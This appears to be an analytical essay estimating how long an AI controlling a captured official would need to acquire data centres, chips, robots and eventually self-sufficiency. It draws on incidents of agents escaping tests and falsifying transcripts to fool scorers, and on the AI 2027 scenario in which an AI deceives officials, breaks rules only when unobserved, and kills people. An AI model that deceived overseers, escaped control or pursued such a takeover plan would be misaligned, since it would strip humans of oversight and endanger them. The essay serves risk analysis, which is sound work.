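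On 29 July, OpenAI found one more saved version from the same family still in use. The search took more than a week after OpenAI had traced the attack, even though the company owned the machines and knew exactly what it was looking for. A government searching for copies on other people's servers would have a much harder job.

OpenAI's response in June was much weaker. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. On 27 June, staff linked the suspicious activity to ExploitGym and to the message board, but they didn't realise how serious it was and let the test continue. Officials could easily make the same mistake with a puppet, by treating a strange order as an error or a minister's whim.

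Pausing also caused relatively little disruption for OpenAI in July, because the main model was a research prototype it had never planned to release. If a government depended on an AI to pay pensions or run its power grid, stopping it would be much more disruptive, and officials would probably want stronger evidence first.

### Why the record may be misleading

The six incidents in the table are too few to estimate a typical window, and they are not independent. The first three involve the same OpenAI server, and agents in the third used what earlier agents had left. Most happened during tests in which developers had removed safeguards, so they are weak evidence of how often such incidents happen in ordinary use.

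The more serious problem is that a list of discovered intrusions leaves out the undiscovered ones. If people noticed half of all intrusions within a week and the other half only after two years, a list compiled after six months would include only those noticed within a week. The Medicare and Anthropic cases, which came to light only because developers went back through old records, suggest that many victims do not notice intrusions.

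That search is continuing. By the time of the Australian hearing, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide and was spending over $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data, using its own models and some 7,000 processors. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped tests or faked results. Many of these incidents may not have involved taking anything.

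Developers' records can also be wrong. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated, by making one command look like another. The changes were small, and the agents' reasoning showed that they were meant to fool the scorer rather than people. But an AI could use the same technique to hide from investigators, and the better it worked, the less likely the incident would be to appear in a table like the one above.

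Cotra, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, calls the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". She may be right that more capable agents would be harder to catch. But the attack is better evidence that agents can seize machines quickly than that they can keep them.

### What human thieves have kept

Human thieves have tried much harder to keep what they took, and some have succeeded. On 21 February 2025, hackers stole about 400,000 units of the cryptocurrency ether, worth nearly $1.5 billion, from the exchange Bybit. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea.

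The thieves had broken into a computer at the company that supplied Bybit's wallet software and altered the web page on which Bybit's staff approved transfers. The staff, including the chief executive, Ben Zhou, saw what looked like a routine payment and signed it. They were authorized to sign and did so voluntarily, but the thieves had decided what their signatures would do. The thieves' control lasted for a single transaction, and Bybit announced the theft the same day.

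Zhou reported that by early March the thieves had converted most of the money into bitcoin and spread it over thousands of accounts. In April, two months after the widely known theft, he said that investigators had frozen under 4% of the money, could still trace about 69%, and could no longer trace about 28%. This is the best evidence in this section that someone can gain a great deal from very brief control and keep it.

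The thieves' success depended on the kind of asset, because no bank can reverse a transfer of ether. They also worked for a state that would not arrest them. An AI could move digital currency just as quickly, but it might have no such protector. Traceable coins are also hard to spend openly, so an AI that kept them might still struggle to buy a data centre with them.

Ordinary bank money is easier to stop. In February 2016, thieves used stolen credentials to send the Federal Reserve Bank of New York 35 payment orders for about $951 million in the name of Bangladesh's central bank. The New York Fed paid five, worth $101 million. Bangladesh soon recovered $20 million that had gone to Sri Lanka, and by the end of the year the Philippines had returned about $15 million more. The thieves or their helpers still had about $66 million, roughly 65% of what the New York Fed had paid out and 7% of what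 they had requested. A finance minister's signature would probably get more of the orders through, but would not make the payments harder to trace.

### The authority officials already give to AI

An AI would not have to deceive or threaten an official who had already handed his decisions to it. In the best-known example, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as his minister for public procurement in September 2025 and said it would gradually take over decisions on government contracts. But the presidential decree made Rama responsible for creating and running the "virtual minister", so Diella's authority belonged to him and he could withdraw it.

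Less formal delegation may matter more because fewer people can see it. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed a law about stolen water meters. Afterwards the councillor who proposed it revealed that ChatGPT had written the text. The law did no harm, and the program had no plan of its own, but the other councillors had voted for an AI's wording without knowing it.

ProPublica reported in June 2025 that a government programmer had used an AI model to pick out contracts that the US Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. The program read only the beginning of each contract and wildly overestimated the value of some. It flagged more than 2,000 contracts, and the department had cancelled at least two dozen of them, although the department said its staff reviewed the decisions.

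In each of these cases a person could overrule the AI, if they had the time and knew what to check. That makes this kind of authority easy to remove once someone distrusts the AI, but an AI that recommends contracts every day has many chances to favour a particular company before then. That company could receive public money within weeks, although if the money was for a data centre, the company would still have to build it.

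## How long it takes to build data centres, chips and robots

The fastest large data centre project of recent years was Colossus, which Elon Musk's AI company xAI (now SpaceXAI) opened in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024. Musk claimed that his team brought 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips online in 122 days (Fortune, 2024). xAI used an empty Electrolux factory, so it did not have to put up a building (Bisnow, *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*). The 122 days also exclude the time Nvidia took to make the chips.

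xAI's second site in Memphis took longer. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, a record based on satellite images and company documents, dates the first land clearing to the end of February 2025 and the first working cluster to October, nearly eight months later. That cluster's computers drew about 239 megawatts. By mid-June 2026, after fifteen and a half months, the figure had risen to 946 megawatts and the site had cost about $36 billion. Bisnow had suggested in 2025 that a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) might be possible three months after the first 200 megawatts, but it took about eight months to get close.

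Other companies have been slower. Bisnow cites an estimate of around 15 months for large clusters built by firms such as Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to a gigawatt of total power. The one-year figure was xAI's own projection for Colossus 2.

In the earlier model, a captured official stays under control for eight months on average. He would have about a 61% chance of staying under control for the four months that the first Colossus took to build, and a 38% chance of doing so until Colossus 2's first cluster was running. The chance falls to about 14% for Colossus 2's first gigawatt and below 1% for the slowest site in Epoch AI's range.

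### What an official could and could not hurry

A captured official could be most useful for getting permits. xAI installed gas turbines for Colossus 2 just over the state border in Mississippi, and Epoch AI thinks it may have done so to get approval faster. Local opposition also slows companies down. Lordstown, Ohio, has banned future data centres, and people in Michigan have opposed a site planned there for Stargate, OpenAI's construction programme, according to Epoch AI. A governor or president might be able to override such objections by signing an order.

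Connecting to the electricity grid can take much longer than getting a building permit. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that the typical American power project completed in 2023 had taken nearly five years from requesting a connection to starting operation. An official could move one project to the front of the queue, but developers can already avoid part of the wait by generating their own power. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes how the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, will start with its own gas generators and connect to the grid later. But by the end of 2025 the main gas turbine makers had several years of orders, so a government in a hurry would have to take turbines meant for another customer.

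Once a data centre has a roof, workers still have to install the power equipment, the racks of chips and the network. Epoch AI allows 150 days for this when it estimates opening dates. By then the official has signed everything, and the AI only needs him to stay in office.

Building data centres also takes many workers. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* gives a workforce of over 5,000 for the 1.2-gigawatt Abilene site and, at the same rate, about 417,000 for 100 gigawatts. The United States has 8 million construction workers and about 800,000 electricians, who may or may not be included in that total. It could easily staff one extra site, but staffing fifty would mean taking electricians off other projects, and their employers would ask why.

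Expanding chip production takes longer than building the data centres that house the chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, began building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and reached volume production in late 2024. Despite strong US government support, TSMC reported delays in 2023 because it could not find enough skilled workers, and it brought in technicians from Taiwan. The most advanced machines for printing circuits onto silicon come only from the Dutch company ASML, which American and Chinese officials cannot order to speed up production.

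AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which comes almost entirely from three companies. One of them, Micron, had sold its entire 2026 output before the year began. It started building a new memory factory in Idaho in 2023, and at the end of 2025 it expected the factory to produce its first silicon wafers in mid-2027. A captured minister could divert memory from other buyers but could not increase the supply within a year.

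China offers some evidence of what official support can achieve when chips are scarce. Its government wants large AI data centres and has few problems with local objections. Yet Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. American export controls, which no Chinese official can lift, probably explain much of the difference.

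Humanoid robots are at a much earlier stage than chips. In March 2025 a team of robots made by the Chinese company UBTech lifted boxes, assembled parts and checked quality in a Zeekr car factory, and a later model can change its own batteries, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Shimabukuro (2026) reports that Tesla ended production of two car models in Fremont, California, in early May 2026 and planned to assemble its Optimus robots on the same line by late July or August. Musk would not commit to a number of robots, so the plan is evidence of how fast a company hopes to convert a line, but gives little indication of how many robots the line will produce.

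| Asset | Recent time | What an order could speed up | What it could not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre in an existing building | 4 months | Permits, use of the building | Installing the chips |
| New data centre of about a gigawatt | 1 to 3.6 years | Permits, land, place in the queue for equipment | Construction and fitting out |
| Grid connection for a power plant | Nearly 5 years | Place in the queue | Making turbines and transformers |
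| Advanced chip factory | About 3½ years | Permits, subsidies | Specialised machines, training staff |
| Memory factory | About 4 years, as planned | Permits, subsidies | Specialised machines, training staff |
| Robot assembly line in a car factory | About 4 months, as planned | Use of the factory | Making the robots useful |

An official could save the AI most of this time by giving it something other people had already built. A new tenant at a data centre needs only a contract and access to the machines. SpaceXAI owns Colossus 2, for example, but Anthropic and the software company Cursor also run programs there, and Anthropic's arrangement began in the same month that the site approached a gigawatt.

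Hiding a site of this size afterwards would be very difficult. Epoch AI finds data centres in satellite images by looking for the huge chillers that keep the chips from overheating. If a research group can do this with public images, a government that wanted its data centre back could find it too.

### Brains, bodies and broken elbows

An AI that held such a site would still need people to keep it running. In June 2026, Cotra and Lee debated in Asterisk magazine how long this will remain true. Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not be self-sufficient within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20%.

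Lee bases his forecast partly on robots he has written about. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where Starship's delivery robots, little more than boxes on wheels, delivered lunches. They worked well, and he expected them to be everywhere soon. The company has grown a great deal since then, but most places still don't have them. The robots needed no major technical breakthrough, so he suspects that repairs, human support and thin profit margins held them back. He thinks that even after someone builds a humanoid robot with all the relevant human abilities, it would take another 10 to 20 years to make 100 million to a billion cheap, repairable ones.

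Cotra points out that companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots. They are not very useful yet, and she thinks this is mainly because their control software is not good enough. If so, better AI could make existing robots useful quite suddenly.

Lee thinks robots' bodies are also a problem. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick up a fragile object without crushing it. Matching that is harder than making a robot dance, though the dancing looks impressive. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, raised the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers lack even the sensors to record what a hand feels. She also gave the usual reply, that a robot might manage with different sensors, as self-driving cars use lidar and radar to compensate for their cameras' weaknesses.

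Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, agrees with Cotra on this in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He notes that people have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, and that amputees farm and weld with prostheses made of two rigid hooks. These examples are good evidence that simple machines could do much more than they do now if a patient, intelligent operator controlled them. They are weaker evidence that such machines could do everything, because amputees have other people around to help with the tasks they can't do.

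Lee's strongest point is that a robot whose elbow motor wears out every week has to keep going back to the factory, whereas a human body can work for decades. Cotra asked whether he would extrapolate the trend if everyone agreed that the robots were good enough and production was doubling every year. He accepted that costs fall predictably as production grows, but said that reliability does not improve as predictably. Ten years ago Waymo's self-driving software handled 99% of situations correctly, and nobody could tell how long it would take to reach 99.99%.

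Repair matters even more to an AI whose puppet has just fallen from power, because suppliers would presumably refuse to sell it replacement parts. It would need either a large stock of spares or robots that can make them.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Lee also thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving only the machines and the textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault, and much of this knowledge isn't in any book. TSMC's trouble finding staff in Arizona suggests he is right that such knowledge is hard to move, even when the people who have it are alive and willing to help.

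Cotra suggested that developers might train AI systems on this work because automating it would be profitable, or that the systems might become so good at learning that they could learn it from textbooks and experiments. Her ten-year forecast depends on companies automating physical work and software at the same time.

Lee was not sure that the profits would be large, because chip factories have probably automated most routine work already. The remaining work is mostly fixing machines when they fail, and replacing the people who do it might save their salaries without producing many more chips. Cotra replied that the gain would come from building more factories, since AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can supply. She seems to have the better argument here, because a shortage of trained people limits how fast the industry can expand, as well as affecting what it pays in wages.

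Collier asked about the other industries that chip factories depend on, where the incentive to automate may be much weaker. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do most of that work. She compares this to language models, which learned coding, conversation and history at around the same time from very broad training, after decades of programmers automating arithmetic and chess separately. If physical skills develop like that, nobody will need to design a special machine for each job in a quartz mine.

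Lee expects specialised robots to stay cheaper than humanoid ones. A robot bolted to the floor can do 95 to 99% of a task if a person brings it a box of parts, so a company has little reason to pay for one that can walk. Factories would then be extremely productive but still depend on people. He therefore treats humanoid robots as the best sign of how close self-sufficiency is, and would shorten his forecast if companies began making large numbers of cheap, reliable ones, even if their hands were clumsy.

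Cotra would look for automation of any kind in the industries that support AI, and would like to see graphs of how fast robot hands are improving and how many robots companies make. If general-purpose robotics stagnated for the next couple of years, she would lengthen her forecast.

Cotra also thinks very intelligent AI might skip conventional robots by directing laboratory work to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee accepts that a sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find some such route but thinks it could take decades. Neither offered much evidence about this possibility, though a good deal of Cotra's confidence in the shorter dates may depend on it.

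In her original post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra wrote that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical obstacles would delay the AI industry by more than a couple of years once AI systems were capable enough, because the companies in it are keen to automate and could buy reluctant suppliers. The record so far partly supports her. Companies have built data centres very quickly, but chip and memory factories still take three or four years.

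### How many people an AI would need

An AI that still needed some human workers might be able to manage without most of them. Cotra asked Lee to imagine a thousand unskilled workers wearing cameras and earpieces, with an AI telling them what to do at every step. She later explained that she meant thousands of people working alongside millions of robots. Lee thought the AI would need something closer to tens of millions of people, though he was unsure of the exact number.

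His reason is that the leftover jobs are scattered around the world. Somebody has to climb a telephone pole to replace a cable, and somebody else has to be at a particular mine in Chile when a machine there jams. Even if each job takes a person only 1% of the time it used to, one person cannot be in both places. The argument is convincing for the present economy, which uses an enormous variety of products, but an AI that wanted only to keep its own chips running might get by with fewer products and fewer mines.

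Cotra and Lee roughly agree on how many people it takes to sustain today's AI systems. Cotra guesses tens of millions, and Lee did not dispute it. Cotra would like someone to map the whole supply chain and track how the number falls.

The puppet argument depends heavily on how many people the AI needs. Cotra notes that once that number falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough. A captured official could assign a thousand engineers to an AI in a month, and some might stay after he was exposed if the AI paid them well. He could not secretly assign tens of millions of people, and they would have to keep working after learning that the AI had been giving the orders.

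Lee thinks a society of people following instructions through earpieces would be technically possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, but he doubts that people would put up with it. They might accept it for good wages, as long as they did not think of themselves as an AI's servants.

### AI 2027 and the special economic zones

People might build the robots and factories willingly, as Shulman suggested. An AI gets its industry this way in AI 2027, a scenario that Kokotajlo and four colleagues published in April 2025. The dates are illustrative, since the group already expected somewhat later ones at publication, but the intervals between events show how long the group thinks the process would take.

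In the darker of AI 2027's two endings, a superhuman AI called Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to most senior American officials around December 2027. It could try to seize power openly then, but people might still "pull the plug", so it waits. It helps write policy and trades favours, and it breaks rules only when it is sure nobody will catch it. During 2028 it persuades the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, while China's AI persuades Beijing of the same about America. Both governments set up special economic zones, where they waive regulations and an AI plans production. Workers move there for very high pay, and Agent-5 directs them through phones and glasses. By the end of the year the zones are making a million robots a month. By late 2029 people are economically unnecessary, and in mid-2030 the AI kills them.

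Agent-5 therefore needs officials to trust it for about two years before it can do without people. The scenario's summary describes the US government as "sufficiently captured" during the robot build-up, but the control goes undetected because officials believe they are making their own decisions. The scenario evidently treats a few weeks of control as too short. Agent-5, though superhuman, takes the slow route because it cares more about certainty than speed.

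The two years depend mainly on how fast factories can change what they make. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that a million superintelligent AI systems could convert them about five times faster than American industry switched to war production in the 1940s. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber factory in the spring of 1941 and took about three years to reach its goal of one bomber an hour. Five times faster would be about seven months. At the wartime pace, the zones in AI 2027 would need two and a half years for the conversion instead of roughly six months of 2028, and Agent-5 would have to remain trusted for about four years in all.

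If companies now make 10,000 humanoid robots a year, they would have to double production about ten times to reach a million a month. At one doubling a year, which was Cotra's example of a clear trend, that would take about ten years. AI 2027 describes reaching that rate in less than a year by converting large existing factories to make robots.

The early zones would also be vulnerable because, as Kokotajlo and Lifland note, the robot economy depends at first on materials from human mines and on trade with the human economy. A government that discovered the deception in early 2029 could cut off supplies that the large robot industry could not yet replace, but by then the AI would have many of the weapons.

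### Converting car factories

Kokotajlo told Luisa Rodriguez in a September 2025 interview that a company with superintelligent AI would probably buy car factories or partner with them, since robots use similar parts. The machines would include mining and construction equipment, autonomous vehicles and machine tools, chosen for how quickly they could build more factories, and most would not look human.

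Until the robots existed, the company would pay millions of people to do the work. An AI could watch an unskilled worker through a phone camera and tell him where each part goes. Rodriguez's summary suggests that a robot economy could follow within months. Kokotajlo expects physical production to be a bigger obstacle than teaching the robots, but he thinks growth could eventually become extremely fast. Grass doubles in a few weeks with only sun and water, so in principle a collection of machines could too.

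Grass shows that physics allows such speed, but that is little reason to expect it in the first few years, when the AI would be working with Ford's and Toyota's equipment. An AI behind a puppet would be most exposed in those years, because millions of employees could stop work and some of them would probably see something suspicious.

### Forethought and Binder on industrial growth

*The industrial explosion*, by researchers at Forethought, divides this kind of growth into three stages. AI systems first direct human workers, which might raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, in factories that can reproduce themselves about once a year. Very small machines come last. People stay necessary throughout the first stage, so the AI would need their cooperation for at least those few years.

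Binder estimates the second stage from US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. If machines did all the work and all output were reinvested, output could double about once a year with 2017 production methods. Allowing for construction delays, it would still double in well under two years. If people consumed half the output, it would double every 20 months. Growth can be this fast because the supply of workers would no longer limit production, and because a $30,000 robot that replaced a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks.

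Starting from today's economy would be slower. Binder calculates that even if human-level AI already existed, total production would take several years to double the first time, because there are few autonomous robots and few machine tools for making them. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and two more to double again. Robot production could reach tens of millions within a few years.

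Binder also argues that if machines could do all but one task in twenty, everyone could move to those remaining tasks, and production could grow twentyfold before the economy ran short of workers. That is a good answer to doubts about growth. But the economy could become twenty times larger and still depend entirely on people, much as Lee expects, and it would stop if they walked out. An AI without a friendly population needs an economy that can run without human workers.

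Even annual doubling would be slow for an AI that kept only a little industry. Suppose it fled with a thousandth of a country's automated industry. After ten years of doubling, it would have about as much as the country had when it fled, but the country's industry could have grown a thousandfold too. Binder notes that a two-year lead in such an economy means four times the production. Once a puppet was exposed, the government hunting the AI would usually have that lead.

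The kind of government may also affect the pace. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Davidson and MacAskill of Forethought, discusses whether authoritarian regimes might industrialise faster, since they can override objections more easily. For this purpose, a dictator under an AI's control would be more useful to it than a prime minister, but neither could produce trained chip engineers just by ordering it.

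The forecasts differ partly because they count from different starting points. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* separates limits on making AI more intelligent from limits on using it to change the economy, such as the time factories take to build. Binder counts from when human-level AI exists and considers only the economic limits. Cotra counts from today and includes both. An AI capable of secretly running a government may have already overcome most of the limits on intelligence, so the time it needs could be closer to Binder's several years than to Lee's fifty.

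### Comparing build times with the window

The table combines these estimates for the four degrees of independence. Its times for existing assets assume an official cooperates and nobody interferes. The entry for armed protection is the least certain, because the build times don't measure how long a government takes to choose an ally.

| Degree of independence | Time to take over what exists | Time to build it | Window needed |
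|---|---|---|---|
| Rented or stolen machines | Hours to days | None | Days |
| Owned facilities | Days to weeks | 4 months in an existing building, 1 to 3.6 years for a new gigawatt site | Days for a transfer, months or years for construction |
| Armed protection | Perhaps weeks to months, if a willing state already has soldiers and a site | 1 to 4 years, if it needs new data centres | Usually months |
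| Self-sufficiency | Impossible until people have automated the industry | About 2 years in AI 2027 and longer on Binder's figures, once AI is capable enough; from 2026, 10 years is better than even odds for Cotra and 50 is the median for Lee | Years |

In a few days, an AI could copy itself to other machines and take over existing property. In several months, it could fill an empty factory with chips, as xAI did, or negotiate with another state, but it could not finish building a chip factory. Agent-5 needs about as much time as the historical captors who held a ruler for two or three years had, but it also has two governments that want to build its robots.

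The time needed to take over a self-sufficient industry is the entry most likely to change. If companies automated mines, power stations and chip factories over the next decade, that time could fall to the hours or days that an AI might need to redirect a robot army.
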